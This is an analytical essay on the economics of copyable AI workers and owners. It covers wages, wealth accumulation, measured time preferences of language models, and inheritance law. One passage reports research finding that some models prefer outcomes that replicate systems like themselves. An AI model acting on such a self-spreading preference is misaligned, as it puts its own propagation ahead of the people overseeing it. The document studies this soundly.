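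Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work, meaning what those resources could earn in their best other use. This is close to the cost of making and running the chips when they are plentiful, but can be far higher when they are scarce.

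Bostrom expects capital, including AI, to earn all income, while Hanson expects wages to make up a growing share of world income. Most of this apparent disagreement is about whether to count an AI's earnings as capital income or wages. If a company owns the lawyer, the whole $20,000 counts as capital income. If the lawyer owns itself, the same money counts first as a wage, and $15,000 of it then goes to whoever financed the hardware.

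### What AI workers cost now

Developers charge for AI work by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares the cost of an hour's worth of debugging when a software engineer does it and when an AI does. The engineer might earn $50 to $100. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, would need between 100,000 and a million tokens, which cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million.

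Over a working year of 2,000 hours, that comes to $2,000 to $20,000 for the AI system and $100,000 to $200,000 for the engineer. The price of a token has to cover chips as well as power, so the right comparison is with the lawyer's $20,000 floor rather than its $5,000 running cost. The gap between wage and floor that makes copying profitable therefore already exists for some tasks, but not for whole jobs, since a model that can do an hour of debugging cheaply may be unable to do other parts of the engineer's work.

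Denain and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI's hardware could support about 7 million such workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. They started from about 19 trillion tokens a day, which equals the output of 80 million people if a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length instead gives between 2.4 million and 24 million people. The 7 million figure is a compromise between the two methods and applies only to tasks the model could do.

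Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has figures for the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Running an open model about as capable as GPT-5, the chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second on requests of typical length for coding agents, and 500 million on very long requests. If that model needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, the chips could do the daily work of some 65 million to 650 million people at the typical coding length, and 5 million to 54 million at the very long one. The human workforce is over three billion people.

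This capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would match the human workforce on tasks the models can do sometime between mid-2027 and mid-2031. It is uncertain whether this rate can last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so building even faster would require dramatic economic changes.

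Demand for tokens seems to be growing even faster, by around tenfold a year, although the evidence is indirect. *Is a compute crunch coming?* therefore predicts that the price of using large models will rise and that everyday users will move to smaller models that improve quickly. If so, chips are the scarce input for now, and an AI system that owned itself would pay much of its earnings to whoever owned the chips.

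### Holding wages up

A lineage that is the only supplier of some skill can keep its pay above the floor by limiting its own numbers. Hanson compared this to software, which companies sell for much more than the cost of an extra copy because they have to recover the cost of writing it. Suppose it costs $2 million to train the first lawyer in a narrow specialty, and the skill never goes out of date. At 10%, interest on the $2 million is $200,000 a year. This adds $2,000 to the wage each copy needs if 100 copies share it, and $20,000 if only ten do. If each copy would otherwise need $20,000 a year, lawyers in a specialty with work for only ten must therefore earn $40,000 each.

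It may well pay more than that. A rival who spent another $2 million to train a competitor would have to cut fees to win clients, and the two lineages could easily drive each other's fees down to $20,000, where neither would recover its training cost. A rival who foresees this stays out, so the first lineage can keep charging, say, $60,000. This is presumably why Hanson's formula includes the extra pay needed to get two ems to compete.

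The lineage also has to control its own members, because a copy with no work and a hardware bill to pay would rather take $25,000 than hold out for $60,000. Hanson suggested that some families would therefore decide about copying centrally. Theft is harder to deal with, because an upload who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit ones, as Hanson warned in 1994, and any that reached the open market would end the monopoly.

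Copying reduces diversity, which also protects the pay of AI systems that differ from the widely copied ones. If a client wants a second opinion on a contract, another copy of the same AI lawyer will probably miss whatever the first one missed. A lawyer from a different lineage can charge more for a fresh view, at least until that lineage is widely copied too.

Weak demand limits the number of copies but does little to raise their wage. If clients only need 1,200 lawyers, investors will stop at 1,200, but any lawyer who asks for much more than $20,000 can still lose the job to a new copy. Delay is a more serious obstacle. Hanson pointed out that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, so uploads who had read every relevant book would still take time to become useful.

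Governments could set a minimum wage. Hanson agreed in the io9 interview that this could raise pay, but he expected places that tried it to lose business to places that didn't. The further the minimum wage was above the market wage, the more eagerly firms would evade it by using hidden copies, and he thought preventing this might take draconian enforcement.

### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, accepts the wage argument. After a conversation with Hanson, he wrote on Econlib, an economics website, that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist. He disagrees with Hanson about what kind of worker would earn subsistence wages and how fast the economy would grow.

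In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, also on Econlib, Caplan asked why employers who could pick a tiny number of people to copy wouldn't pick the most "robot-like", humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, he thought, most of Hanson's predictions about em society would be roughly the opposite of the truth. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that human workers have always varied in how long they work and how readily they submit. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, yet we still understand them by analogy with ourselves.

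Hanson and Caplan tried to settle their dispute by having Caplan check five random pages of the book. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson's summary of the debate, Caplan judged the pages 80% wrong, while Hanson put the figure at 63% after going through Caplan's specific points. Caplan's argument is stronger for trained AI systems, because developers can train them directly to comply.

Caplan also charged that most ems would be slaves. He argued that the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know how much the worker could do if pushed. Copying would remove this ignorance, because an employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they achieve, and then punish every later copy that achieves less. Peter McCluskey, commenting on the post, objected that this works only if the tasks stay uniform. An owner who checked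 once a day on ems running a thousand times faster than a human would leave them alone for about three of their years at a time.

Hanson answered that slaves have not been known for being productive, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He also argued that slavery yields little profit when wages are near subsistence. The copying condition supports this second argument. Owning the undemanding lawyer saves an employer only the $1,000 a year she would have kept at a wage of $21,000, but it saves $80,000 a year at a wage of $100,000. The incentive to keep AI systems as property is therefore strongest before copying has brought wages down, which is also when legislatures would be deciding whether to let these systems own anything.

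Caplan called Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every month his "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning, regulation, natural resources and location would slow growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, and that a city or nation that removed these obstacles could quickly dominate the rest.

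Slower growth would delay the fall in wages but not change how far they fall. If building permits and power connections hold up new data centers for ten years, existing hardware stays scarce for that long, and its owners collect the high rents.

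## Saving, patience and who ends up with the wealth

Workers on a subsistence wage have little pay left to save. Once copying has pushed wages down that far, wealth grows mainly out of existing wealth, as owners earn a return, spend part of it and reinvest the rest. If a group earns a return *r* and has a consumption rate *c*, its wealth grows at *r* − *c* a year. For AI owners (A) and humans (H), the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth therefore grows at

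(*r*ₐ − *c*ₐ) − (*r*ₕ − *c*ₕ).

If both groups earn the same return, their shares of wealth change only because they consume at different rates. A boom that raises everyone's return makes both groups richer without changing how fast the shares move.

Suppose AI owners start with 1% of all wealth and consume 1% of what they own each year, while humans consume 4%. If both earn 10%, AI wealth grows at 9% a year and human wealth at 6%, so the ratio of AI to human wealth grows at 3%. With continuous compounding, the ratio takes ln 99 ÷ 0.03, or about 153 years, to rise from 1:99 to 1:1. AI owners need another 153 years to go from half of all wealth to 99%. If AI owners earn 20% while humans still earn 10%, the ratio grows at 13% a year and the groups are level after about 35 years.

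| AI owners' starting share | AI owners' return | Years until the groups are level | Growth in human wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 153 | 9,800-fold |
| 1% | 20% | 35 | 8-fold |
| 0.1% | 10% | 230 | 1,000,000-fold |
| 0.1% | 20% | 53 | 24-fold |

AI owners that start with a tenth as much wealth take only about 50% longer to reach the same share, because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting wealth ratio. In every row, humans' share of wealth falls even as they become much richer. The example's assumption that returns stay constant is hard to believe in the 10% rows, since returns would almost certainly fall long before human wealth had grown 9,800-fold.

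The 20% rows depend on AI owners earning twice what humans earn for decades. They might pick better investments, or buy hardware for new copies while wages are still above the floor. But humans could lend to the same copies or buy shares in the same ventures, and the gap would narrow as more of them did so. The gap would last only if something kept human money out, such as a legal restriction or a kind of investment that only an AI system can judge.

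The number of copies does not appear in the formula, so it matters only if it changes the lineage's return or its consumption rate, which it easily can. If each member of a lineage with $1,000,000 spends $1,000 a year on things it wants, the consumption rate is 0.1% with one member, 1% with ten and 10% with a hundred. At a return of 10%, the wealth of the hundred-member lineage stops growing unless its members earn more than their costs.

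Wages matter most to the group that owns less. Suppose the humans in the first row own $99 billion and the AI owners $1 billion. If neither group saves from wages, they own equal amounts after 153 years. If only the humans save $1 billion a year from wages, it takes 158 years. If only the AI owners do, it takes about 70, and if both do, about 75. Saving $1 billion a year is worth as much to the humans as an extra $17 billion at the start, which adds about a sixth to what they own. To the AI owners it is worth an extra $11 billion, which multiplies what they own by twelve.

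AI owners on a subsistence wage could not save any of it, so they would have to build up this stake before wages fell. Humans could keep their share of total wealth by saving an extra 3% of their wealth out of wages each year (a tax could close the same gap). But to keep saving at that rate, they would need their wages to grow as fast as their wealth, and competition from copies pushes wages down.

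### The most patient household

Consumption rates differ partly because of *time preference*, how much less an agent values a benefit that comes later. Patient agents have a low time preference. One standard model assumes that an owner lives forever, lives off its capital, and gets the same satisfaction from every 1% rise in spending. Each year, such an owner consumes a share of its wealth equal to its time preference. The humans in the example would then have a time preference of 4% a year and the AI owners 1%.

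In a 1928 paper on saving, the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed this for an economy that has reached a steady state and where nobody can borrow. The most patient household owns all the capital, and everyone else spends exactly what they earn in wages.

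This result is harsher than the example because the return on capital is no longer fixed. As owners accumulate machines, each extra machine adds less to output, so the return falls. When the return is 10%, owners with a time preference of 4% and those with one of 1% both save. When it drops to 4%, the less patient owners stop saving. The patient owners keep saving, which pushes the return below 4%, and the others begin to sell their capital and spend the proceeds. By the time the return settles at 1%, the less patient owners have sold all their capital.

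Borrowing makes things worse for the impatient, because it in effect lets them spend their future wages in advance. According to *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013), Truman Bewley proved in 1982 that without a limit on borrowing, everyone but the most patient eventually consumes nothing.

Whether an economy always reaches Becker's end state is less certain. When economists model time in discrete steps, such as years, wealth can move in cycles or even chaotically, and in one example the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger showed that when time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's original model, the most patient household owns everything from some date onward. Becker's result deserves some caution because it depends on how the model divides up time.

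Returns fall in Becker's model because the number of workers is fixed. If copying removes that limit, as in Hanson's growth model, returns could stay high until land or energy ran short. The fixed-return example would then be the better guide for longer. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that with a constant interest rate, the standard model splits households into those whose wealth shrinks away and those whose wealth grows without limit. At the example's interest rate of 10%, the humans and the AI owners are both in the second group.

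Copying also keeps adding new owners. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, studied an economy in which new immortal agents keep arriving with no wealth and existing agents ignore the newcomers' interests. Copies that start with nothing would be in a similar position. The most patient agents may still end up with all the capital, but the economy can also settle into a state where less patient agents permanently hold some of it. A plausible reason is that the steady arrival of agents without capital keeps the return on capital high enough for less patient agents to save.

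### Which investors survive

A patient investor can still invest badly. Economists have long argued that markets weed out people who make bad decisions, whatever their reasoning. Blume and Easley's survey of this work, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), begins with Armen Alchian's 1950 remark that "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability".

In 1992, Blume and Easley modeled investors who all reinvest the same share of their wealth. The investor whose bets came closest to the true odds eventually held everything. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that accurate beliefs also win when investors choose how much to save, provided they are equally patient. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let patience differ too. They assumed complete markets, where people can insure against or bet on every possible event. Whether an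 investor keeps any wealth in the long run then depends only on patience and beliefs.

In the simplest version of their model, the wealth ends up with the investor who has the lowest sum of time preference and a penalty for misjudging the odds. Suppose one important event each year has a 50% chance of happening, and the humans know this. If the AI owners always put the chance at 62%, their penalty is about 3 percentage points a year, which cancels their entire advantage in patience. A systematic error of this size seems quite possible for a group of copies, since they tend to share their mistakes.

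Blume and Easley also found that these conclusions can fail in incomplete markets, where people cannot trade against some risks. Real markets are incomplete, so the theorems show which traits tend to help an investor survive but don't guarantee that patient, well-informed owners will end up with the wealth.

### Lineages that copy too little or too much

A copyable owner also has to decide how much of its wealth to spend on copies. Hanson predicted that selection would favor lineages with the highest long-term return on all their investments, including copies, training and leisure. On this view, lineages too reluctant to copy themselves would lose out, and so would those that made copies just because they liked having them.

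Suppose three lineages start with $1,000,000 each, hardware costs $50,000 a copy and other investments return 10% a year. For every million dollars a lineage owns, it has profitable work for ten copies, each of which earns 30% a year on the cost of its hardware. Each further copy loses 10% a year on that cost. The first lineage makes no copies and earns 10%. The second makes ten, puts the remaining $500,000 into other investments and earns 20%. The third spends everything on twenty copies and earns 10%, because the last ten lose money.

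The third lineage starts with twice as many copies as the second but falls behind after eight years. After twenty years, the second has $38 million and 383 copies, while the third has under $7 million and 135 copies. The shy lineage has as much money as the third but no copies.

Hanson therefore expected selection to eliminate "frills" that don't pay for themselves in higher productivity, but not to make copies as poor as possible. Leisure that makes a worker more productive would survive. He thought children would usually be a poor investment, because copying a trained adult is cheaper than raising a child.

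Selection would also change attitudes to death. Hanson imagined a copy that might earn a lot but would probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse to make such a copy. Others would see its end as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and Hanson expected selection to favor people with the second view.

He added in a footnote that successful lineages would be roughly neutral toward long-term risk until they owned about all the world's wealth, and that this seemed to imply roughly logarithmic attitudes to risk over short periods. An owner with logarithmic attitudes cares about proportional changes in its wealth, so doubling it is exactly as good as halving it is bad.

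Suppose a lineage can bet on a fair coin once a year, tripling its stake if it wins and losing the stake if it doesn't. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so betting everything every year gives the highest average wealth, nearly 58 times the starting amount after ten years. But that average comes entirely from the 1-in-1,024 chance that the lineage wins all ten bets and multiplies its original wealth by 59,049, and if it loses even one bet, it ends up with nothing.

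A lineage that stakes half its wealth each year ends up where it started after five wins and five losses. One that stakes a quarter ends with 1.8 times its original wealth, and no other fixed fraction does better. An owner with logarithmic utility would also stake a quarter, following the Kelly rule of maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth.

The limit at total world wealth matters to Hanson's argument because, without it, a risk-neutral owner would bet everything every time. The vast prize in the one lucky case would make up for the losses in all the others. With the limit, after enough bets, the lucky case can no longer pay enough to justify the risk.

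In the coin example, the whole lineage wins or loses each bet together. If 1,024 copies instead each bet their entire share on a separate coin and then pool the results, about half of them win, and the lineage's wealth grows by about 50% a year with little risk. A lineage that shares its winnings can therefore be cautious as a whole while its members take enormous risks, much as Hanson's argument about failing copies suggests.

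Later research on evolutionary finance partly supports the Kelly rule. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes a result that the rule resists displacement by similar strategies even in incomplete markets. The rule doesn't always give the fastest growth in the short run, though, because prices depend on what other investors do. In Blume and Easley's complete markets, attitudes to risk don't affect survival because, roughly speaking, an investor who bets too cautiously or too boldly can make up for it by saving differently.

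### How evolution sets patience

Natural selection may also have shaped human time preference. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) explain in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* that, in the simplest biological model, an organism should discount the future at its death rate plus the population's growth rate. It should discount for death because it may not live to use what it saves, and for population growth because offspring born now can have offspring of their own by the time later ones arrive.

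Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, found that selection favors agents who act as if they give every future generation the same weight as their own. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that these agents' discount rate would equal the long-run rate of population growth. Hansson and Stuart estimated this rate at between zero and a few percent a year, based on European population growth since 1500. Collins notes that people in rich Western countries save much less than this theory predicts.

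Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, added sexual reproduction. Imagine a mother who gives something up so that her daughter can benefit one generation later, when the daughter is as old as the mother is now. The daughter carries only half her mother's genes. A gene for making this sacrifice therefore breaks even only if the benefit is twice the cost. If *s* is the share of genes the two have in common, *T* the length of a generation in years and *p* the rate of population growth, the interest rate should be

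*i* = −ln(*s*) / *T* + *p*.

If *s* is one half, a generation lasts 28.9 years and the population doesn't grow, this gives 2.4% a year, close to observed long-run interest rates.

For an exact copy, *s* is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the factor of one half disappears and only population growth remains. Rogers's formulas give this result when the giver and the receiver are the same individual, and Robson and colleagues' model of asexual reproduction also lacks the factor. In a single-sex model, Chu and two coauthors also found an interest rate equal to population growth. All these papers are about living organisms, so applying them to software copies is an inference.

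Rogers's argument itself also has problems. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment under the same title, point out that a 20-year-old mother could save for her newborn daughter over 20 years and a 30-year-old mother over 30 years. If both investments have to double, the first needs a return of about 3.5% a year and the second only 2.3%. One market interest rate cannot match both. Robson and colleagues later found that sexual reproduction may make a species more patient, because parents put more into their own survival and so can expect to live longer. If so, reproducing without sex would not make copies more patient.

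The inference also requires an exact copy, and developers regularly replace their models with new versions. When generations are short, even slight differences between versions raise the discount rate substantially. If a new version appears every year and the present one cares 90% as much about what its successor gets as about what it gets itself, the formula gives a discount rate of about 10.5% a year. To be as patient as Rogers's humans, it would have to care roughly 97.6% as much.

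In Hanson's growth model, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, a growth rate of 83% a year. Selection in such a world would favor a lineage that turned down any investment returning less than that. Such a lineage is impatient in the biologists' sense but has no reason to spend on luxuries. Money now is worth more to it than money later because it can use the money to make more workers.

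Living indefinitely is evidently not enough to make an owner save. Companies and churches don't die of old age, yet none has come close to acquiring most of the world's wealth by saving. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why such organizations don't save more, given that financial returns have long exceeded economic growth. He considers whether genes still control how much we discount the future, or whether humans are too bad at long-term planning to be trusted with it. He leans toward a third explanation, that cultures haven't yet found good general ways to make long-term plans and keep managers from misusing the assets. A copyable owner that managed its own savings might avoid such misuse. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson expects competition eventually to favor organizations that can plan far ahead.

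### How patient are language models?

Trained AI systems have not been through this kind of selection, so we have to test whether they are patient. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. They left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

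GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward delayed by time *t* keeps 1/(1 + *kt*) of its value. Larger models generally fitted this curve better than smaller ones. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. If *k* is 0.1 per month, a reward keeps 91% of its value after one month and 14% after five years. If it kept losing about 9% of its remaining value every month, only 0.3% would be left after five years. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future.

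But the shape of the curve doesn't show how patient a model is, because a high *k* makes a hyperbolic discounter very impatient. Hyperbolic discounters also often plan to start saving next year and then, when next year comes, prefer to spend.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates for language models, measured with a standard 27-question survey that offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later. The models' discount rates, *k*, were below 0.005 per day, between an eighth and a third of the human figure of about 0.013. Under the hyperbolic formula, a person with the human rate would give up $100 today only for at least $334 in six months. At the models' rates, the minimum would be roughly $129 to $178.

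The models looked more patient than people, but even their answers implied a required return of at least 29% over six months. Taken literally, these figures mean that neither humans nor models would invest at 10% a year, yet many humans do. Answers to such surveys are therefore a poor guide to consumption rates and don't support a figure as precise as 1%.

The models' patience was also unstable. Reasoning step by step made a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) more biased toward the present, and made one with 8 billion unexpectedly patient. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 960 variations of a prompt offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts required the money within one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model still chose the larger sum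 about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a similar experiment with sums of about $25, $55 and $85. A consistent chooser should be more willing to wait when the extra payment is larger or the delay shorter. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern.

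These tests may measure a model's estimate of human patience rather than its own. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a researcher asked a model how it had chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and slightly less money sooner. The model replied that it had no preferences and no use for money, and had estimated what a typical impatient human would choose. Models' explanations of their choices aren't always accurate, but this one is plausible because models learn from a lot of text about how people behave in these experiments.

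*EconEvals* (2025) tests patience by telling models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and another sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. It then calculates an implied interest rate for models that answer consistently. This is useful for judging a financial assistant, but a good assistant might recommend patience to a client and still spend its own money at once.

None of these tests gave a model its own money and let it decide over time how much to spend and how much to invest. They asked models to choose between sums paid at different dates, and there is little reason to expect an AI owner to save as those stated choices suggest.

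Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rank outcomes in which AI systems with varying degrees of similarity to themselves were replicated. The rankings correlated moderately with how far each outcome would spread similar systems, with some models scoring above 50%. If this preference carried over to real decisions, some lineages might make too many copies, which would reduce their share of wealth in Hanson's model.

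### Goals, lifespans and speed

A developer could deliberately make an AI owner patient or impatient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the 4-billion-parameter model's choices by altering its internal activity while it ran. At the most effective setting, the odds that it preferred a long-term answer to a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold, and reversing the change made it favor short-term answers.

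Ordinary training would affect how much an AI owner saves, because the goals it instills would affect when the owner has reason to spend. An AI owner that wanted to cure a disease as soon as possible might spend 15% of its wealth a year on research. At a return of 10%, its wealth would then shrink by 5% a year while the humans in the example grew richer. One that wanted to prevent as many deaths as possible over the next thousand years might invest nearly everything for decades.

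Developers also train AI agents to finish their current task. Hanson observed in *Long Views Are Coming* that machine-learning systems trained to win at the end of a game still mostly react to the current situation. Agents can now work on a single project for days, but saving over 35 years requires planning much further ahead. An agent that spent all its money on computing power for today's task could be excellent at its job and never accumulate any wealth.

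A copy that cares only about itself and expects its operator to shut it down tonight has even less reason to save, so it should spend its money today. If it instead identifies with its weights, it may leave the money to the other copies. Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that a developer could train a model to take either view of itself.

A fast AI system can be impatient in calendar time even if it is patient in the time it experiences. A system that runs 100 times as fast as a human brain has a century of experience in a year. If it discounts by 1% for each year of experience, a dollar due in one calendar year is worth only 37 cents to it. Hanson noted that interest rates would seem smaller to fast uploads, so they would find investing less attractive. If they could also build wealth faster, market interest rates would rise, and slower people would be much more tempted to save. Humans might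 then be the more patient owners. A lineage of AI systems could avoid this by leaving its long-term decisions to copies that run slowly, as Hanson suggested for uploads.

Only some AI owners need to be patient for this to happen. Suppose that 99% of AI wealth belongs to owners who spend everything they earn, and the remaining 1% belongs to a lineage that consumes 1% of its wealth a year. That lineage starts with 0.01% of the world's wealth. If it and the humans both earn returns of 10%, it matches the humans' wealth after about 307 years, twice as long as in the original example. If the lineage earns 20% while the humans still earn 10%, it takes about 71 years.

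The same arithmetic applies to thrifty humans. A family or foundation that consumed 1% of its wealth a year and earned the same return as the AI owners would keep pace with them indefinitely, no matter how much other humans spent.

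## Inheritance when owners need not die

An inheritance tax makes a family fall behind an equally thrifty AI owner that never dies and so never pays the tax. If the state takes 40% of the family's wealth at each death, once every 30 years, the family keeps 60% each time. This lowers the growth rate of its wealth by −ln(0.6) ÷ 30, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. After ten deaths in 300 years, the family has 0.6% of what it would have had without the tax.

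In the earlier example, humans consume 4% of their wealth a year, AI owners consume 1%, and both earn the same return. A levy of this size on all human wealth would widen the gap between their growth rates from 3 percentage points to 4.7. AI owners who start with 1% of all wealth would then own as much as humans after 98 years instead of 153. This assumes the government spends the money. If it invested the proceeds for the public, rich families would lose wealth but humans as a group would not.

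Even without a tax, death passes wealth to people with different spending habits. Suppose a mother who consumes 1% of her wealth a year leaves everything to a son who consumes 4%. Thirty years later, he has 59% less than she would have had, a larger loss than the 40% levy would cause. A new copy of a patient AI owner starts out as patient as its source. Dividing an estate does less damage than the levy or the change in habits, because two parents who leave everything to two children reduce neither total human wealth nor wealth per person.

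### Estate taxes in 2026

The US federal estate tax rate is 40%, but it applies only above an exclusion, which the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill* page lists as $15 million for 2026. An estate of $20 million owes $2 million, which is equivalent to losing 0.35% a year over 30 years. For an estate of $1 billion, the equivalent annual loss is 1.67%. Most American families owe nothing, so the 1.7% figure applies only to the very rich.

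The UK also charges 40%, but from a much lower threshold. *What are the current rates and allowances for Inheritance Tax (IHT)?*, a guide for tax advisers, lists an allowance of £325,000 per person and up to £175,000 more for a home, both frozen until April 2031. A couple can pass on up to £1 million untaxed, according to the government's Tax Confident website, though the allowance for a home shrinks once an estate exceeds £2 million. If a single person leaves £1 million and no home, the tax is £270,000, a drag of about 1% a year.

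Death also prompts people to give money away, and the UK encourages this by cutting the inheritance tax rate from 40% to 36% if at least a tenth of the taxable estate goes to charity. On £1 million above the threshold, a £100,000 gift costs the other heirs only £24,000. An owner that expects to live forever never has to decide whether to leave money to charity or to heirs.

Companies don't die either, but estate taxes still reach their wealth when their shareholders die. The same would be true of an A-corp, since humans would own its shares. An AI system that owned itself would have no mortal shareholders, so its savings could escape estate tax for as long as it kept running.

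### When has a copyable owner died?

Existing law does not define death for an AI owner, and each obvious definition has odd results. If the end of any copy counts as a death, then among the ten AI lawyers with $6,000 each, a death would occur whenever a copy finished its work and shut down. No American estate tax would be due, because $6,000 is far below the exclusion. The exclusion would also be a per-head claim, since ten copies could together leave $150 million untaxed. If lawmakers removed the exclusion for AI owners, the lineage could keep its property by never shutting down one of its members.

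If death meant only the end of the last copy, it would be very rare. A lineage with members in several data centers could lose nine members to a fire and still have an owner for all its property.

If a backup is stored, anyone with the lawyer's weights, instructions and memory could restart it, so being switched off looks more like a coma than death. With $60,000 invested at 5%, the lawyer earns $3,000 a year, but one copy's power and hardware cost $20,000 a year. If it can't find work, it could choose to store itself, leave the money invested and arrange to be restarted in a century. Ignoring the small cost of storage, the money would by then have grown to $7.9 million.

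The law already has rules for people who disappear. Courts in many places can presume people dead after seven years' absence, and US states take custody of bank accounts that nobody has touched for a few years. Similar rules could apply to a dormant AI owner without anyone having to decide whether it was dead, though the AI could probably avoid them by running briefly every year.

### Giving property to a copy

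An AI system that can copy itself need not die, so it can keep property that a human would eventually have to leave to someone. If it wants a copy to have money, it can transfer the money when it makes the copy. It needs a will mainly in case of accidents.

Most death taxes would miss lifetime gifts from an AI that need not die. In the UK, as the Institute for Fiscal Studies explains, a gift counts toward inheritance tax only if the giver dies within seven years. An 80-year-old might die in that time, but an owner that doesn't die will always outlast it. To avoid the tax, the giver must also stop benefiting from the gift, so someone who gives away a house has to pay market rent to go on living there. AI copies that pooled their money might fail this test, but that would matter only if the giver eventually died.

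The US taxes large gifts made during life, and taxable gifts use up the giver's exclusion (Foley & Lardner, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Permanently Increases the Lifetime Estate*). Each giver can also give each recipient $19,000 a year tax-free, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A parent with three children could therefore give them $57,000 a year, and an owner with 1,000 copies could give them $19 million if each copy counted as a separate recipient. If the law treated all the copies as one person, moving money between them would not be a gift.

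Some inheritance taxes are due even when nobody has died. The UK charges 20% on some lifetime transfers, mainly those into trusts, and many trusts then owe up to 6% of their value above the threshold every ten years. The ten-year charge works out to up to about 0.6% a year and is the closest British law comes to an estate tax on an owner that never dies.

If a copy ended without leaving a will, someone would have to decide who its heirs were. Inheritance law ranks relatives by marriage and descent. The copy's source could count as its parent, but if both remember the same past, they could equally count as siblings. A lineage could avoid the question by naming heirs in advance, but it would have to name them carefully, because "my oldest copy" might describe ten copies that all remember writing the will.

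### Landowners that never died

Medieval English lords had a similar problem with monasteries. When a tenant died, the lord could collect a payment from the heir, manage the land if the heir was a child, and take the land back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so once it owned the land, this income stopped.

Edward I responded in 1279 with the first of two statutes on *mortmain*, or "dead hand". In the text reproduced in Fordham University's *Statute of Mortmain*, the king complained that lords were losing their land rights and the realm the services that supported its defense. He forbade anyone to transfer land into mortmain. If someone did, the immediate lord had a year to seize the land. After that, the right passed to the lord above him and eventually to the king. A second statute, *Quia Emptores*, restated the prohibition in 1290, and Parliament did not repeal that clause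 until 1960.

The monasteries kept acquiring land anyway. Jones (1975), in *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348*, studied the records of Crowland Abbey, Thorney Abbey and Spalding Priory. All three bought licenses from the crown. In 1314, Thorney received permission to acquire land worth £20 a year, an allowance it did not use up until 1392. It also evaded the law scores of times, partly by having nominees acquire land on its behalf. Jones found that Thorney gained a sizeable minority of its new land between 1279 and 1348 through these evasions. The monasteries finally lost their holdings when Henry VIII dissolved them and confiscated their land in the 1530s.

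Applying this history to AI owners is an inference. But a modern tax authority would have the same difficulty as the kings, because much of the revenue from property depends on owners dying. A copyable owner could also evade a ban on acquiring land more easily than Thorney could. The abbey had to find people willing to act as its nominees, whereas an AI owner could copy itself to create one.

### How long can the dead control property?

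English judges worried more about donors controlling property long after death than about monasteries. Under the *rule against perpetuities*, which they developed from the late 17th century, a gift of property was valid only if it was certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made. A man could leave land to his first grandchild to reach 21, but he couldn't dictate who would own it 300 years later.

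Lawyers stretched the period by naming a large, well-documented family, often a royal one, and counting from the death of its last living member. A 1928 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive describes a will that postponed distribution until 20 years after every descendant living on September 6, 1926 had died. The newspaper expected the heirs to wait at least a century and to spend heavily on proving that all those people were dead.

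If an AI owner could serve as the living person in such a clause, the period might never end. In a 1932 case about money left for the care of dogs, an Irish judge held that only human lives count. England and Wales have since replaced the calculation with a fixed limit of 125 years for new trusts. In any case, the rule would do little to a copyable owner that held its own property, because it restrains people from controlling wealth after they die, and this owner would still be there to make the decisions.

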